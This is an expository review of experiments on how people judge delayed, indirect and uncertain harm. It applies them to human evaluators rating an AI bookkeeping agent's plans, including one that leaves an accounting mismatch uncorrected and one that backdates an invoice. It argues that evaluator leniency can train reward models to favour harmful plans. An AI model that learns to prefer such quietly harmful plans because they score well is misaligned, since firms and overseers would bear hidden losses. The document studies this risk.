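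In these experiments, people judged an action and the person behind it rather than choosing the better plan. It makes sense to blame people less for harm they couldn't have foreseen, but an evaluator's rating of an AI agent also affects what the agent does next. If evaluators are lenient about harm at the end of a long causal chain, the reward model will give higher scores to actions that cause such harm, even if the leniency is fair. Developers might get more useful answers by asking evaluators which result they would prefer than by asking whether the agent did anything wrong.

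### Indirect harm without any delay

People can judge remote harm less harshly even when the outcome is the same. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported in 2002 that people think it worse to cause harm directly than to cause the same harm as a by-product. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated part of that work with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 online workers in the United States.

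In one scenario, an official wants to break the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. The official can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper has to stop a parasite and can either painlessly poison the animals it breeds in, which wipes out five species, or poison the parasites with something that wipes out five species as a side effect. Participants said which option was worse, or that the two were equal.

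Among the American workers, those who thought the direct option worse outnumbered those who thought the indirect one worse by 15 percentage points in the liver scenario and 26 in the zoo scenario. Among the students, the gap was 33 points in both scenarios, even though they had studied such biases in class. The American effects were 0.24 and 0.36 standard deviations, well below the 0.70 that Royzman and Baron had found with 54 people. So the preference for indirect harm seems real but modest.

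Neither scenario involves a difference in delay. In the zoo, the keeper is also sure of losing five species either way, so the indirect harm is no less likely and no harder to foresee. This supports the second view in one respect, because it shows that people judge indirect harm less harshly even when the delay is the same. It also suggests that foreseeability isn't the only factor. Plan A causes harm directly, by freezing invoices, whereas plan B leaves a problem alone and lets other events cause the harm. Some evaluators might prefer plan B for that reason even if both losses were certain and fell on the same day.

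### Separating distance from what comes with it

The cleanest test of this view would change the delay and hold everything else fixed. Researchers have done something similar with physical distance. Many people feel a stronger duty to help someone nearby than someone far away, but a nearby victim usually differs in other ways too. You may see the person's trouble yourself, belong to the same community, or have a better chance of helping.

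In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that isolated distance from these factors, and found that distance itself made no difference to how strongly people felt obliged to help. The researchers supported this finding with Bayesian statistics, which, unlike an ordinary significance test, can measure support for the absence of an effect.

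Closeness may matter more when the question is whether to harm someone. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes work by Federica Alfeo and colleagues, who set out to separate the effect of closeness to the victim from that of the type of action, such as pushing a person rather than pulling a lever. Feeling physically close to the victim made people less willing to sacrifice that person to save others. Both results could be right, because a duty to help a stranger differs from a decision to sacrifice one. An agent's choice between plans A and B involves causing or allowing harm, so it isn't obvious which result applies better.

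A test for delay could copy Nagel and Waldmann's method. Suppose an agent has set a timer that will delete a customer's only copy of a file. One group of evaluators reads that the timer will go off tomorrow, and another that it will go off in six months. In both versions the customer is the same, nobody can stop the timer, and the customer will need the file on the day it disappears. Both versions also have a single causal link of the same strength. If the second view is right, the two groups should judge the agent about equally harshly. A side-by-side version of the test would also be useful, since people who see both dates might think they are supposed to take the date into account, or might notice that it shouldn't matter.

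But the confounds are harder to remove for delay than for distance. A victim on another continent exists now and needs help now, and distance alone doesn't give anyone an opportunity to fix the problem. During a six-month delay, however, the customer could make another copy, close the account or go out of business. An experimenter can tell participants that none of this will happen, but they may not believe it. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue raised the same doubt about telling people that a delayed reward is certain. If the group with the later date were more lenient, defenders of the second view could always say that participants still had some doubt, which makes the view hard to refute and is a weakness as well as a strength.

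### What changes if the second view is right

Suppose this view is right and D is 1 for every evaluator. Many of them could still choose plan B, like the evaluator who put its risk at 13%. Misjudging one step is enough to produce that figure. An evaluator might accept the 50% chances for the last two steps but overestimate the bookkeeper, and put the chance that the mismatch goes unnoticed at 52% instead of 80%.

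The main reply to the second view is that, outside the laboratory, delay almost always brings extra steps, which make it easier to doubt that the harm will happen. An agent trained on evaluators' choices will therefore still learn to leave mismatches alone.

However, if a longer chain makes harm less likely, people are right to give that harm less weight. They go wrong only if they discount it too much, for instance by hearing that the overall risk is 20%, which already accounts for the chain, and then lowering it again because the penalty seems remote. The experiments on causal chains show that people become more lenient as links are added or weakened, but not that they become more lenient than the true odds justify.

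Even when the two views predict the same bad choices, they call for different remedies. If evaluators care too little about the future, a developer could try to make them care more, perhaps by asking them to picture a future victim's face or imagine a child who steps on broken glass decades from now. If evaluators care enough but misjudge the causal chain, those exercises won't correct the misjudgment, and could make it worse by leading evaluators to give unlikely harms too much weight. Such evaluators need to know that the database feeds into the tax return, how often the bookkeeper checks it, and what happened to other firms that made the same mistake. Engelmann and Waldmann's results give some reason to expect this information to help, since learning that a link existed changed people's judgments far more than its position in a chain did.

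Information is only a partial remedy. It wouldn't remove a preference for indirect harm, which persisted when the zookeeper was certain of the outcome. Facts about the tax office also wouldn't persuade people like the respondents in Cropper and colleagues' surveys who chose the present programme because they thought one should live day by day.

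## The view that distance in time makes judgment harsher

On the first two views, delay either lowers the weight of a harm or leaves it unchanged. Some psychologists have argued instead that people condemn a wrong more severely the further away it is in time. They base this on construal level theory, an account of how people picture things that are not in front of them.

### Principles and excuses

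According to the theory, people picture distant events abstractly and close ones in detail. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues give the example of a friend's wedding in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025). A year ahead, you think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from your hotel.

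This matters for moral judgment because moral principles are abstract, while the circumstances that excuse breaking them are usually details. Suppose the bookkeeping agent plans to backdate an invoice by a day so that a customer held up by a website fault still gets a discount the firm had promised. An evaluator thinking abstractly would see a falsified record, while one thinking about the details would also see that the agent is keeping a promise and harming nobody. If the theory is right, an evaluator will judge the plan more harshly when the agent intends to carry it out next year rather than tomorrow.

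*Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) reports four studies in Israel that tested the idea. The studies used scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule but the details make the act harmless. In one, a woman cuts a worn-out national flag into cleaning rags. In another, a family considers eating a dog that was killed by a car. In a third, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception.

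The first study looked at how people describe such acts. When the flag scenario was set further in the future, according to *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, people chose "desecrating a national symbol" over a plain description of cutting up a flag. The other three studies collected moral judgments. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, who later repeated them, describe the designs:

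- In the second study, 58 people imagined the three acts happening either tomorrow or in a year, and judged them more harshly when they were a year away.
- In the third, 40 people judged six acts either from their own viewpoint or from that of someone they knew. They were harsher from the other person's viewpoint, which the theory treats as another kind of distance.
- In the fourth, 47 people judged good deeds with a less flattering side, such as a fashion company whose gift to the poor raises its sales. They found these more virtuous when they were a year away. The theory therefore predicts that distance makes judgments more extreme, and harsher only when the act is bad.

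*Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (Agerström and Björklund, 2009) reports a similar pattern in three experiments. People judged others' questionable behaviour, set in either the near or the distant future. They thought the distant behaviour more wrong and felt angrier about it. They also blamed it more on the person's character and less on the situation, which explained part of the effect. The main comparison involved about 140 people, and its reported significance level implies a difference in judged wrongness of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

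*Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (Agerström and Björklund, 2009) reports five further experiments on choices between selfish and altruistic acts. When the choice was further off, people expected to feel guiltier about being selfish and considered selfishness more immoral. This was mainly true of people with strong moral values. In a press release on idw, a science news service, Agerström suggested that charities ask donors for automatic payments that start in six months.

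### Conflicting replications

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of time. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, first tried to extend it by putting people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind instead of moving events into the future. In their first experiment, 34 American students thought about staying healthy. Half wrote why they would want to, then why that reason mattered, and so on towards broader goals. The other half wrote how they would do it, in increasingly specific steps. Everyone then judged the flag, dog and incest scenarios, and one about a student who cheats in an exam.

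The students who had been thinking about why were more lenient than the others, although the theory predicts that they would be harsher. Their average severity rating was 2.5, against 3.7 for the others, where 5 was the harshest. Three more experiments had similar results. In one, 46 students judged more familiar misconduct, including a girl who leaves a party without getting help for a friend who may have alcohol poisoning. In another, 32 students judged good deeds, and those with the concrete frame of mind were more approving. The last used a different exercise to change the frame of mind of 42 students.

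Gong and Medin then repeated the Israeli study that compared tomorrow with next year. Žeželj and Jokić later did the same in Belgrade. The three laboratories got three different results:

| Laboratory | Participants | When people judged the acts more harshly | Gap on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 58 | Next year | About 0.7 |
| United States | 36 | Tomorrow | 1.4 |
| Serbia | 116 | No reliable difference | 0.1 |

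(The Israeli gap is worked out from the averages for all three samples combined, assuming that half of each sample judged each date.)

Across all 210 people, the date made almost no difference. The combined data are consistent with an effect of at most about 0.19 standard deviations in the direction Eyal and colleagues predicted. The effect could still differ between countries, since it varied reliably from one laboratory to another. Gong and Medin suggest that American students may have heard the mitigating details as poor excuses. But samples as small as 58 and 36 can produce large gaps by chance.

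The rest of the Belgrade project was just as mixed. Distance in time made no reliable difference to how 84 students judged good deeds. Among 105 students, taking another person's viewpoint made judgments harsher by about 0.6 standard deviations, as it had in Israel. Thinking about how rather than why also made judgments harsher among 48 students, as Gong and Medin had found.

In a published reply, Eyal, Liberman and Trope acknowledged a "lack of consistent" effects of time. They suggested that some results were reversed because asking why someone broke a rule may bring excuses to mind. When they tested this with 83 students, those who considered why reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the moral value at stake. In the same exchange, Gong and Medin pointed out in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)* that none of the studies of time they reviewed had checked whether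 distance made people think more abstractly.

Calderon and colleagues have since tested that step on a much larger scale. In an experiment with 2,941 people, part of a project involving 78 laboratories, distance in time made people's descriptions of actions more abstract by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the 1998 study they were repeating. The original explanation now looks weak. But they did not ask for moral judgments, so distance could still make people harsher for some other reason, such as the focus on character that the Swedish experiments found.

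Feedback on AI may depend more on whether evaluators focus on how or why an action was done than on its timing. Evaluators who read an agent's log step by step might judge the agent more harshly than those who read a summary of what it was trying to achieve. However, participants in these studies were not judging an AI, and the difference across the three laboratories was modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

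Some evidence also suggests that people are more lenient about wrongs in the distant past. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, questioned 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants heard about seven serious wrongs, such as wife-beating and cheating a stranger at a market. They rated how bad each act was, then rated it again as if it had happened long ago. In all seven societies, people thought the acts were less bad if they had happened long ago.

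Fessler and colleagues had predicted this on evolutionary grounds. Condemning a wrong can protect someone's standing in their own group, but they gain little by condemning one that no longer affects anyone around them. The design may have exaggerated the effect, because people asked to rate the same act again with one detail changed can infer that the detail ought to matter. Leniency about past wrongs also does not imply leniency about future ones, which people can still prevent.

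### Moving the act or moving the harm

Even if the Israeli results had held up, we could learn little from them about plan B, because the scenarios delayed the whole act, not only its harm. In the distant version of the flag scenario, the woman cuts up the flag next year. The scenarios were also designed to be harmless, so people had no delayed harm to judge.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of distance by describing three mistakes that each cost a firm $400:

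- The agent makes a mistake today, and the firm loses the money today.
- The agent will make the mistake in six months, and the firm will lose the money that day.
- The agent makes a mistake today, and the firm loses the money in six months.

Eyal and colleagues' study of time resembles a comparison between the first two cases. The experiments on construal level theory did not test whether people judge the third case differently from the first, which is the question for plan B.

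The theory could be stretched to cover late harm, but it does not predict whether delay would make judgment harsher or milder overall. An evaluator might picture plan B's distant penalty simply as "breaking the tax rules" and forget that a bookkeeper may catch the error, which would make plan B look worse. But a vague picture of the harm could also make it less upsetting, just as people felt less distress about Mary's accident when it was decades away.

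The date of the act matters when a long-running agent submits a plan for approval. Suppose the agent proposes to backdate one invoice tomorrow and another next year. If Eyal and colleagues are right, an evaluator will object more to the second. Gong and Medin's replication suggests the evaluator will object more to the first. Given the Belgrade result, a developer has little reason to expect evaluators to be consistently harsher on either one.

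### Dread of a harm to come

Studies of pain provide more direct evidence about late harm. Many people choose to have pain soon, whereas they would put it off for as long as possible if they simply discounted it. In *Pain Now or Later*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2015) asked 77 Chinese students when they would like to have a painful operation. The students read that it would work equally well at any time and that their disease would not get worse. They could wait up to a month, but 74% chose a time within the next day. Economists call this negative time preference, meaning that a later harm seems worse than the same harm now.

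Students who chose an early operation most often said that waiting would make them anxious. The economist George Loewenstein called the unpleasantness of anticipating a future harm "dread". Dread was not the students' only motive, since their next most common reason was a wish to recover quickly. In Loewenstein's 1987 study, which Sun and colleagues recount, people would on average pay more to avoid a delayed electric shock than an immediate one. In a later experiment with real shocks, some people accepted a stronger shock to get it over with sooner.

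Story, Kurth‐Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Social discounting of pain*, expressed the idea mathematically. In a slightly simplified notation, the weight of a pain that is certain to come after a delay of t is

weight = h/(1 + at) + c × ln(1 + rt)

The first term is the size of the pain, h, discounted along the hyperbolic curve described earlier. The second is the dread of waiting for it, which rises with the delay, but more and more slowly. The constants c and r determine how large the dread is and how it grows. If dread grows faster than the first term shrinks, people will prefer to have the pain sooner. In the version that best fitted people's choices, dread did not depend on how severe the pain would be, so it can be a large part of the total when the pain is slight.

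Most evaluators judge harm to other people, so it matters whether they take someone else's dread into account. Story and colleagues asked 67 online workers to choose the date of a hypothetical bone marrow injection that would hurt for half an hour, either that week or as much as eight years later. Only three people preferred to delay their own pain, and the group favoured sooner pain just as strongly when choosing for an acquaintance. The average was 0.42 in both cases, on a scale where 0 meant no preference about timing and 1 meant always choosing the sooner pain.

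Dread could in principle change the choice between plans A and B. The evaluator with a D of 0.65 favoured plan B by only $10, so plan A would be the better choice if six months of worry counted as more than $10 of harm.

Money seems to be an exception. In a 2012 study by Harris, also recounted by Sun and colleagues, many people wanted to get pain, embarrassment and social rejection over with, but not a loss of money or property. Story and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The effects of losing money last longer than a brief pain, and people can save or invest the money while they wait to lose it.

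Plan B also differs from a painful appointment in ways that should reduce dread. The patient knows what is coming, but the firm's owner has nothing to dread unless someone mentions the mismatch. The injection was certain, whereas plan B has an 80% chance of costing nothing, and the delay gives the firm time to fix the problem. Dread is more likely to affect feedback on an agent that books medical treatment. Evaluators might reward that agent for choosing the first available slot, and they would often be right to, since Sun and colleagues found that people feel bad while waiting for an unpleasant event.

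For harms other than pain, negative time preference is less common. In a 2009 study by Hardisty and Weber, most people gave delayed harms less weight than immediate ones. The share who gave the delayed harm equal or greater weight was 30% for a loss of air quality and 43% for a disease.

### Delay as part of an unknown risk

People may also find a hazard more threatening when its effects take time to appear. This idea comes from the psychometric paradigm, a method the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed to study how the public sees risks. Participants rate many hazards on qualities such as how dreadful they are and how much control people have over them. Researchers then look for qualities whose ratings are correlated.

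*High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes the two main groups of qualities that ordinary people's judgments of risk follow closely. "Dread risk" covers fear, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. This kind of dread has little to do with the dread of waiting for an injection. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm.

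Plan B has only some features of an unknown risk. The mismatch is easy to overlook and its harm would come late, but accounting errors are familiar, and most firms know roughly what they can lead to. An agent that rewrote the firm's software in a way no employee understood would be a better example of an unknown risk. An evaluator might be wary of that agent because any harm could stay hidden for months.

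The method cannot show that delay causes this wariness. Hazards with delayed effects also tend to be new and hard to observe, and either quality could cause the wariness instead. The way these qualities group together can also change. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tested nine qualities, and the two that consistently formed the "unknown" group were being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. For half of the hazards, a lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group.

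Researchers have recently applied this approach to AI, but to study other questions. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars* uses it to study whether the public will accept self-driving vehicles. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) draws on it to group American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, then compares the groups' concerns about road safety. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* comes closer to the judgments an evaluator makes because it covers particular tasks an AI might do. However, it examines how subjective a task is and how risky an error would be, not how soon the harm would follow. Surveys of concern about AI, such as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, do distinguish immediate from existential risks, but those risks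 differ in far more than their timing.

Even if delay makes an AI system seem riskier, people may not like the system much less. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports on a representative survey in Germany that asked about many uses of AI. Perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor of how much people valued a use, and perceived risk mattered less. If evaluators judge an agent's actions the same way, the $400 in orders that plan B saves today could influence them more than the risk of a penalty.

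## When uncertainty changes the judgment

If people give less weight to delayed harm mainly because they doubt it will happen, changing the odds should change their choices even when the date stays the same. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, which reports six studies with 5,095 Americans. None of the studies involved an AI. In three, people chose between saving lives today and saving lives in the future, with varying odds of success. The other three tested whether doubt makes people care less about the future or whether caring less makes them doubt.

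### Trading certainty against time

In the first study, 246 people each made 44 choices between certainly saving one person alive today and saving ten people in a future generation. The certainty of saving the ten ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Participants made a choice at each of these eleven levels for people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years from now.

Someone who chooses to save the ten future lives at 80% certainty but not at 70% gets an indifference point of 75%. (Law and colleagues subtract this figure from 100, so a higher score means more value placed on the future, but the plain percentage is easier to follow.) People needed more certainty the further away the future generation was. The effect was modest, with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between generations 100 and 100,000 years away.

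Two further studies made the present rescue uncertain as well. In the one-life study, 489 people chose between saving one person now and one person in the future. One version set the present rescue's chance of success at 50% and varied the future rescue's chance, and the other did the reverse. The ten-life study gave 499 other people the same two versions, but with ten future lives against one present life.

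In the table, the second and third columns show how certain a future rescue had to be to match a 50% chance of saving one person now. The last two columns show how certain the rescue of one person now had to be to match a 50% chance of saving the future people.

| Delay | Future rescue, one life | Future rescue, ten lives | Present rescue, against one future life | Present rescue, against ten future lives |
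|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 58.4% | 51.8% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| 1,000 years | 60.1% | 56.6% | 28.5% | 37.1% |
| 10,000 years | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.1% | 32.2% |
| 100,000 years | 65.5% | 62.7% | 21.8% | 29.6% |

The length of the delay had a surprisingly small effect. When the delay was a thousand times longer, the certainty needed to save one future life rose from 58.4% to 65.5%.

People tolerated more doubt about a present rescue than about a future one. Law and colleagues see this as a double standard, in which uncertainty counts for more when the lives at stake are in the future. But anyone who gives future lives less weight would answer this way, even if they treated uncertainty the same in both cases. In the formula D × p × h, a lower D requires a higher p to give the same product. Law and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the choices can't rule it out.

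### Why discounting cannot explain the answers

The formula gives inconsistent values of D, which is supposed to measure how much people value a life a century from now, when applied to both studies. Setting the two options equal gives 0.50 = D × 0.584 for one life in 100 years, so D is about 0.86. For ten lives, it gives 0.50 = D × 0.518 × 10, so D is about 0.10, or about a ninth of the first value.

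Someone with a D of 0.86 should prefer saving the ten future lives once the chance of success passes about 6%, since 0.06 × 10 × 0.86 is just over the 0.5 lives expected from the present rescue. The average participant required a 51.8% chance. Discounting explains the results of the reversed task even less well. With a D of 0.86, a 50% chance of saving ten future people is worth 4.3 present lives, so no one should give it up to save one person today, even if that rescue were certain. On average, participants gave it up once the chance of saving the one person reached 42.7%.

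Participants seem to have ignored most of the difference between one life and ten. They may simply have chosen whichever rescue was more likely to work. A person who does this chooses the present rescue when the future rescue's chance of success is below 50% and the future rescue when it is above 50%. Their indifference point would be 45% or 55%, depending on which they choose when the chances are equal. The averages for 100 years are close to these values.

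*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, provides separate evidence that people judge uncertain rescues this way. In its experiments, participants judged whether someone should carry out a plan that kills some people to save others. They generally favoured sacrificing four people when this was certain to save five, but generally opposed it when there was a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected number saved is also five. Their answers followed the probability of success and depended little on how many people the plan might save.

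Participants may also have drifted towards the middle of the scale. Someone with no firm view about people living in 10,000 years may find it easiest to switch about halfway down the list of percentages. That also produces an indifference point near 50%, whatever the number of lives. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the fixed option's odds were also at the middle of the scale, 50%. An experimenter could separate them by lowering the odds of the present rescue to 20%. People who pick the likelier rescue would then switch just above 20%, people who drift towards the middle would still switch near 50%, and people who weigh lives with a D of 0.86 would switch at about 2%.

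Ignoring expected numbers can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes maximising expected utility as the orthodox response to uncertainty, but notes that it may give implausible weight to tiny chances of enormous outcomes. That concern hardly applies to a 50% chance of saving ten people.

### The people missing from the averages

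The averages in the table leave out a large share of the participants. Law and colleagues could only calculate an indifference point for people who switched exactly once, so they excluded anyone who switched back and forth or never switched at all. The degrees of freedom in their tests, which depend on the number of people analysed, suggest how many remained:

- In the first study, 64 of 246.
- In the one-life study, 154 of 489 when the future odds varied, and 358 when the present odds varied.
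- In the ten-life study, 203 of 499 when the future odds varied, and 317 when the present odds varied.

The exclusions probably made people look more patient than they were. Someone who values a future life at less than half of a present one will choose a 50% chance of saving one person now over even a certain future rescue. They never switch, so the 58.4% average excludes them. When the present odds vary instead, the same person switches at a low percentage and stays in the analysis. This would explain why the second version kept more than twice as many people, and why it implies a lower D for the same century, at 0.365/0.50 = 0.73.

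The typical respondent in Cropper and colleagues' Maryland survey valued saving one life today as much as saving 44 later. At that rate, saving ten future lives is worth only 0.23 of a life saved today, so the respondent would still prefer a 50% chance of saving one person now.

Law and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the choices of all participants. The coefficients imply that the median participant would have needed about 76% certainty, rather than 58.4%, to choose one life in 100 years, and about 67%, rather than 51.8%, to choose ten lives. These figures give steeper discounting, with a D of 0.66 in the one-life study and 0.07 in the ten-life study. The first value is still about nine times the second, so the exclusions don't explain why people gave so little weight to the number of lives.

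### Doubt and concern

People who doubt that anyone can help future generations also tend to care less about them. Doubt might lower their concern, since there is little point in worrying about what you can't change. Or people who don't much care might persuade themselves that nothing can be done.

Law and colleagues first asked 960 people how certain they were that efforts today could reduce the risks facing future generations. The average answer was about 63%. Participants then read that experts agreed the certainty was at best 10%, 50% or 90%, and rated their own certainty again. Finally, they answered questions about their concern for future people, their support for laws to protect them, and whether individuals and governments should do more.

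As expected, people who were more certain at the start showed more concern. But the experts' figure made no statistically reliable difference to any of the three measures of concern. The effects were small but in the expected direction, so Law and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,803 people and only the 10% and 90% figures. People who read the higher figure were 33 points more certain afterward than those who read the lower one. They also scored about 7 points higher (0.24 standard deviations) on the 100-point scale of concern for future people, supported legal reform more strongly, and felt more obligation to future generations.

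Doubt seems to lower concern slightly. Among people who had read the same expert figure, those whose certainty differed by 33 points differed in concern by about 17 points, more than twice the effect found in the experiment. Either something else accounts for much of the link, or some participants moved their ratings towards the experts' figure without fully believing it.

The last study tested whether low concern for future people makes people doubt that efforts today could help. Half of 1,098 people did the exercise about broken glass on a hiking trail, and the other half did a similar one about taking enough water on a hike. The glass exercise raised concern for future people from 61.3 to 65.4, but the two groups were about equally certain that efforts today could help, at 62.7% and 61.8%. Law and colleagues conclude that low concern does not cause doubt.

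That conclusion is too strong, because the exercise raised people's concern by only 0.14 standard deviations. Even if concern's effect on certainty explained the whole link between them, a change that small should have raised certainty by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and the results are compatible with an effect of up to 0.15. Law and colleagues also report a Bayesian test that favoured no effect by about 13 to 1. But tests of this kind compare no effect with a range of mostly much larger effects, so the result is only weak evidence against an effect as small as 0.07.

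People moved only part of the way towards the odds they were given, which may be the most useful finding for AI feedback. In the first of these experiments, people who read that the certainty was 10% reported 38.9% afterwards, those who read 50% reported 54.9%, and those who read 90% reported 71.5%. The 10% group moved a little under half of the way from their original answer to the experts' figure, and the 90% group moved less than a third. An evaluator who reads that plan B carries a 20% risk may likewise settle on a figure between 20% and their original estimate.

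### Weighing known odds

Even when people accept the odds, they don't use them in the same way for every kind of outcome. Nelkin and colleagues measured this with what they call the expected ratio:

expected ratio = (number who might be saved × probability of saving them) / (number who might be killed × probability of killing them)

In one study, researchers varied how many people an action might kill or save and how likely each outcome was. In one scenario, a man could set off a rocket that would destroy a missile and save five people, but might kill bystanders. Participants were about as confident that he should act when the rocket had a 1% chance of killing 100 people as when it was certain to kill one. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Participants judged a risk of causing harm by the expected number of deaths, but they judged a chance of saving people mostly by its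 probability.

This suggests that the description of plan B could matter as much as its odds. If the evaluator reads that leaving the mismatch alone imposes a 20% risk of losing $3,000, they may roughly multiply the two. If they read instead that spending $400 on plan A has a 20% chance of saving the firm $3,000, they may focus on the 20% and conclude that the repair probably isn't worth it. The two descriptions are equivalent, and evaluators trained to look at expected losses might treat them the same way. But the experiments were about killing and saving people, so nobody knows yet how well the asymmetry applies to money.

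Participants were also especially reluctant to make a death certain. They were willing to raise the risk of death for four bystanders from 0% to 25% to save two people, but not from 75% to 100%, although each change adds one expected death. When they had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, they had no significant preference, even though the first option adds many more expected deaths.

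That is a problem for plan A, whose $400 loss is certain. Another of the experiments shows that the problem could get worse when people compare plans side by side. One plan would save two people but certainly kill one bystander, while the other would save the same two people with a 25% chance of killing four bystanders. Participants who saw only one plan were equally confident in it, whichever plan they saw, but those who saw both preferred the 25% chance. If evaluators respond similarly to the firm's records, side-by-side comparison will favour plan B even if both losses would fall on the same day. However, participants may have preferred the 25% chance partly because it spread the risk over more people. That reason would not apply to the agent's plans, which both affect the same firm.

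People also weigh stated odds when a self-driving car makes the decision. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, the higher the pedestrians' risk of injury, the more likely participants were to want the car to save them. Participants tended to favour the pedestrians even when the pedestrians' risk was lower than the driver's. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports comparable results for ordinary traffic, where a car constantly shifts small risks between road users. People in its representative German survey wanted more than just to avoid collisions, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit others.

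### When "might" replaces a number

An agent's report is more likely to contain words such as "might" than exact percentages. In *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, Kortenkamp and Moore (2014) had 140 college students read dilemmas in which killing one person would save many. The students rated the killing less appropriate and less moral when the consequences were uncertain. In a follow-up experiment, neither the change in expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained the lower ratings.

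The wording of the experiment makes the size of the effect difficult to interpret. The uncertain dilemmas used "might" to describe outcomes, and the certain ones used "will". Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, point out that nobody had checked whether participants took "will" to mean certain. In one of their studies, people were less willing to kill one person to save five when the outcomes "will" happen than when they had a probability of "100%". *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) had already found that people put the chances of supposedly certain outcomes well below 100%. Kortenkamp and Moore therefore probably compared two levels of doubt, and a comparison with true certainty might have produced a larger gap.

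In a study of 84 people and 18 dilemmas, Shou and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to endorse an action if they thought its good consequences were likely and its bad ones unlikely. This held both for hands-on harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge, and for harm done at a distance, such as by flipping a switch. The study measured people's beliefs but didn't manipulate them, so it can't show that the beliefs caused their choices.

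The dilemmas can't establish that uncertainty makes people stop weighing outcomes and follow a rule against killing, because refusing to kill is also a way of doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* separates three influences on such answers: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. An uncertain benefit could make people reluctant to kill through any of the three. The difference matters for the bookkeeping agent because a preference for inaction favours plan B, while a norm of keeping accurate accounts favours plan A.

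People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Students in Kortenkamp and Moore's study rated killing one person to save many as more appropriate than moral. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that, in a dilemma about scarce medical care during the pandemic, people were more inclined to choose the action that saved more lives when that action was plausible, but its plausibility did not affect whether they judged it moral. Doubts about what will happen could therefore affect an evaluator's choice between two plans more than they affect the evaluator's rating of how ethical each plan is.

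### Falling back on a default

The clearest comparison of known and unknown odds comes from *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019), which described a self-driving car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, the first experiment had 872 participants, and the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, while others read that the car's systems could not estimate it.

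Participants judged whether a car should stay in its lane and brake, risking a collision with a pedestrian, or swerve, risking a collision with a bystander. Their preferences varied considerably with the pedestrian's risk when they knew the bystander's risk, but less when they didn't. Someone who wants to minimise expected collisions and treats unknown odds as 50% should answer the same way whether the bystander's risk is unknown or known to be 50%. The car should stay in its lane if the pedestrian's risk is 20% and swerve if it is 80%, and either choice is equally good if it is 50%. Meder and colleagues conclude that people treat staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss.

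Even when both risks were known to be 50%, people found staying, the default, more acceptable than swerving. According to the Society for Risk Analysis, more than 85% of participants chose to stay, but only about 70% did so when the bystander's risk was unknown. The 85% figure is hard to reconcile with preferences that varied considerably, so it may not cover every combination of odds. If the figures are comparable, unknown odds made people less responsive to the pedestrian's danger without making them more cautious about swerving.

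A second experiment, with 766 participants, found that a collision also reduced support for the default, staying in the lane, less than it reduced support for swerving. When the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to people's views about how it should behave. When it had swerved, about 40% of people preferred swerving if nobody was hit, compared with fewer than 20% if somebody was.

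Uncertainty doesn't push everyone towards rules. In *Moral Hindsight* (2017), Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer asked 671 Americans to judge one of six decisions by a government or an expert, such as planting genetically modified corn to prevent famine. Each decision could have harmful side effects, and participants weren't told how likely these were. Among those who didn't know the outcome, 31% judged the action impermissible, compared with 43% of those told the side effects had occurred and 19% of those told they hadn't. People who knew the outcome also adjusted their estimates of how likely the side effects had been, a pattern that *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports across ten experiments.

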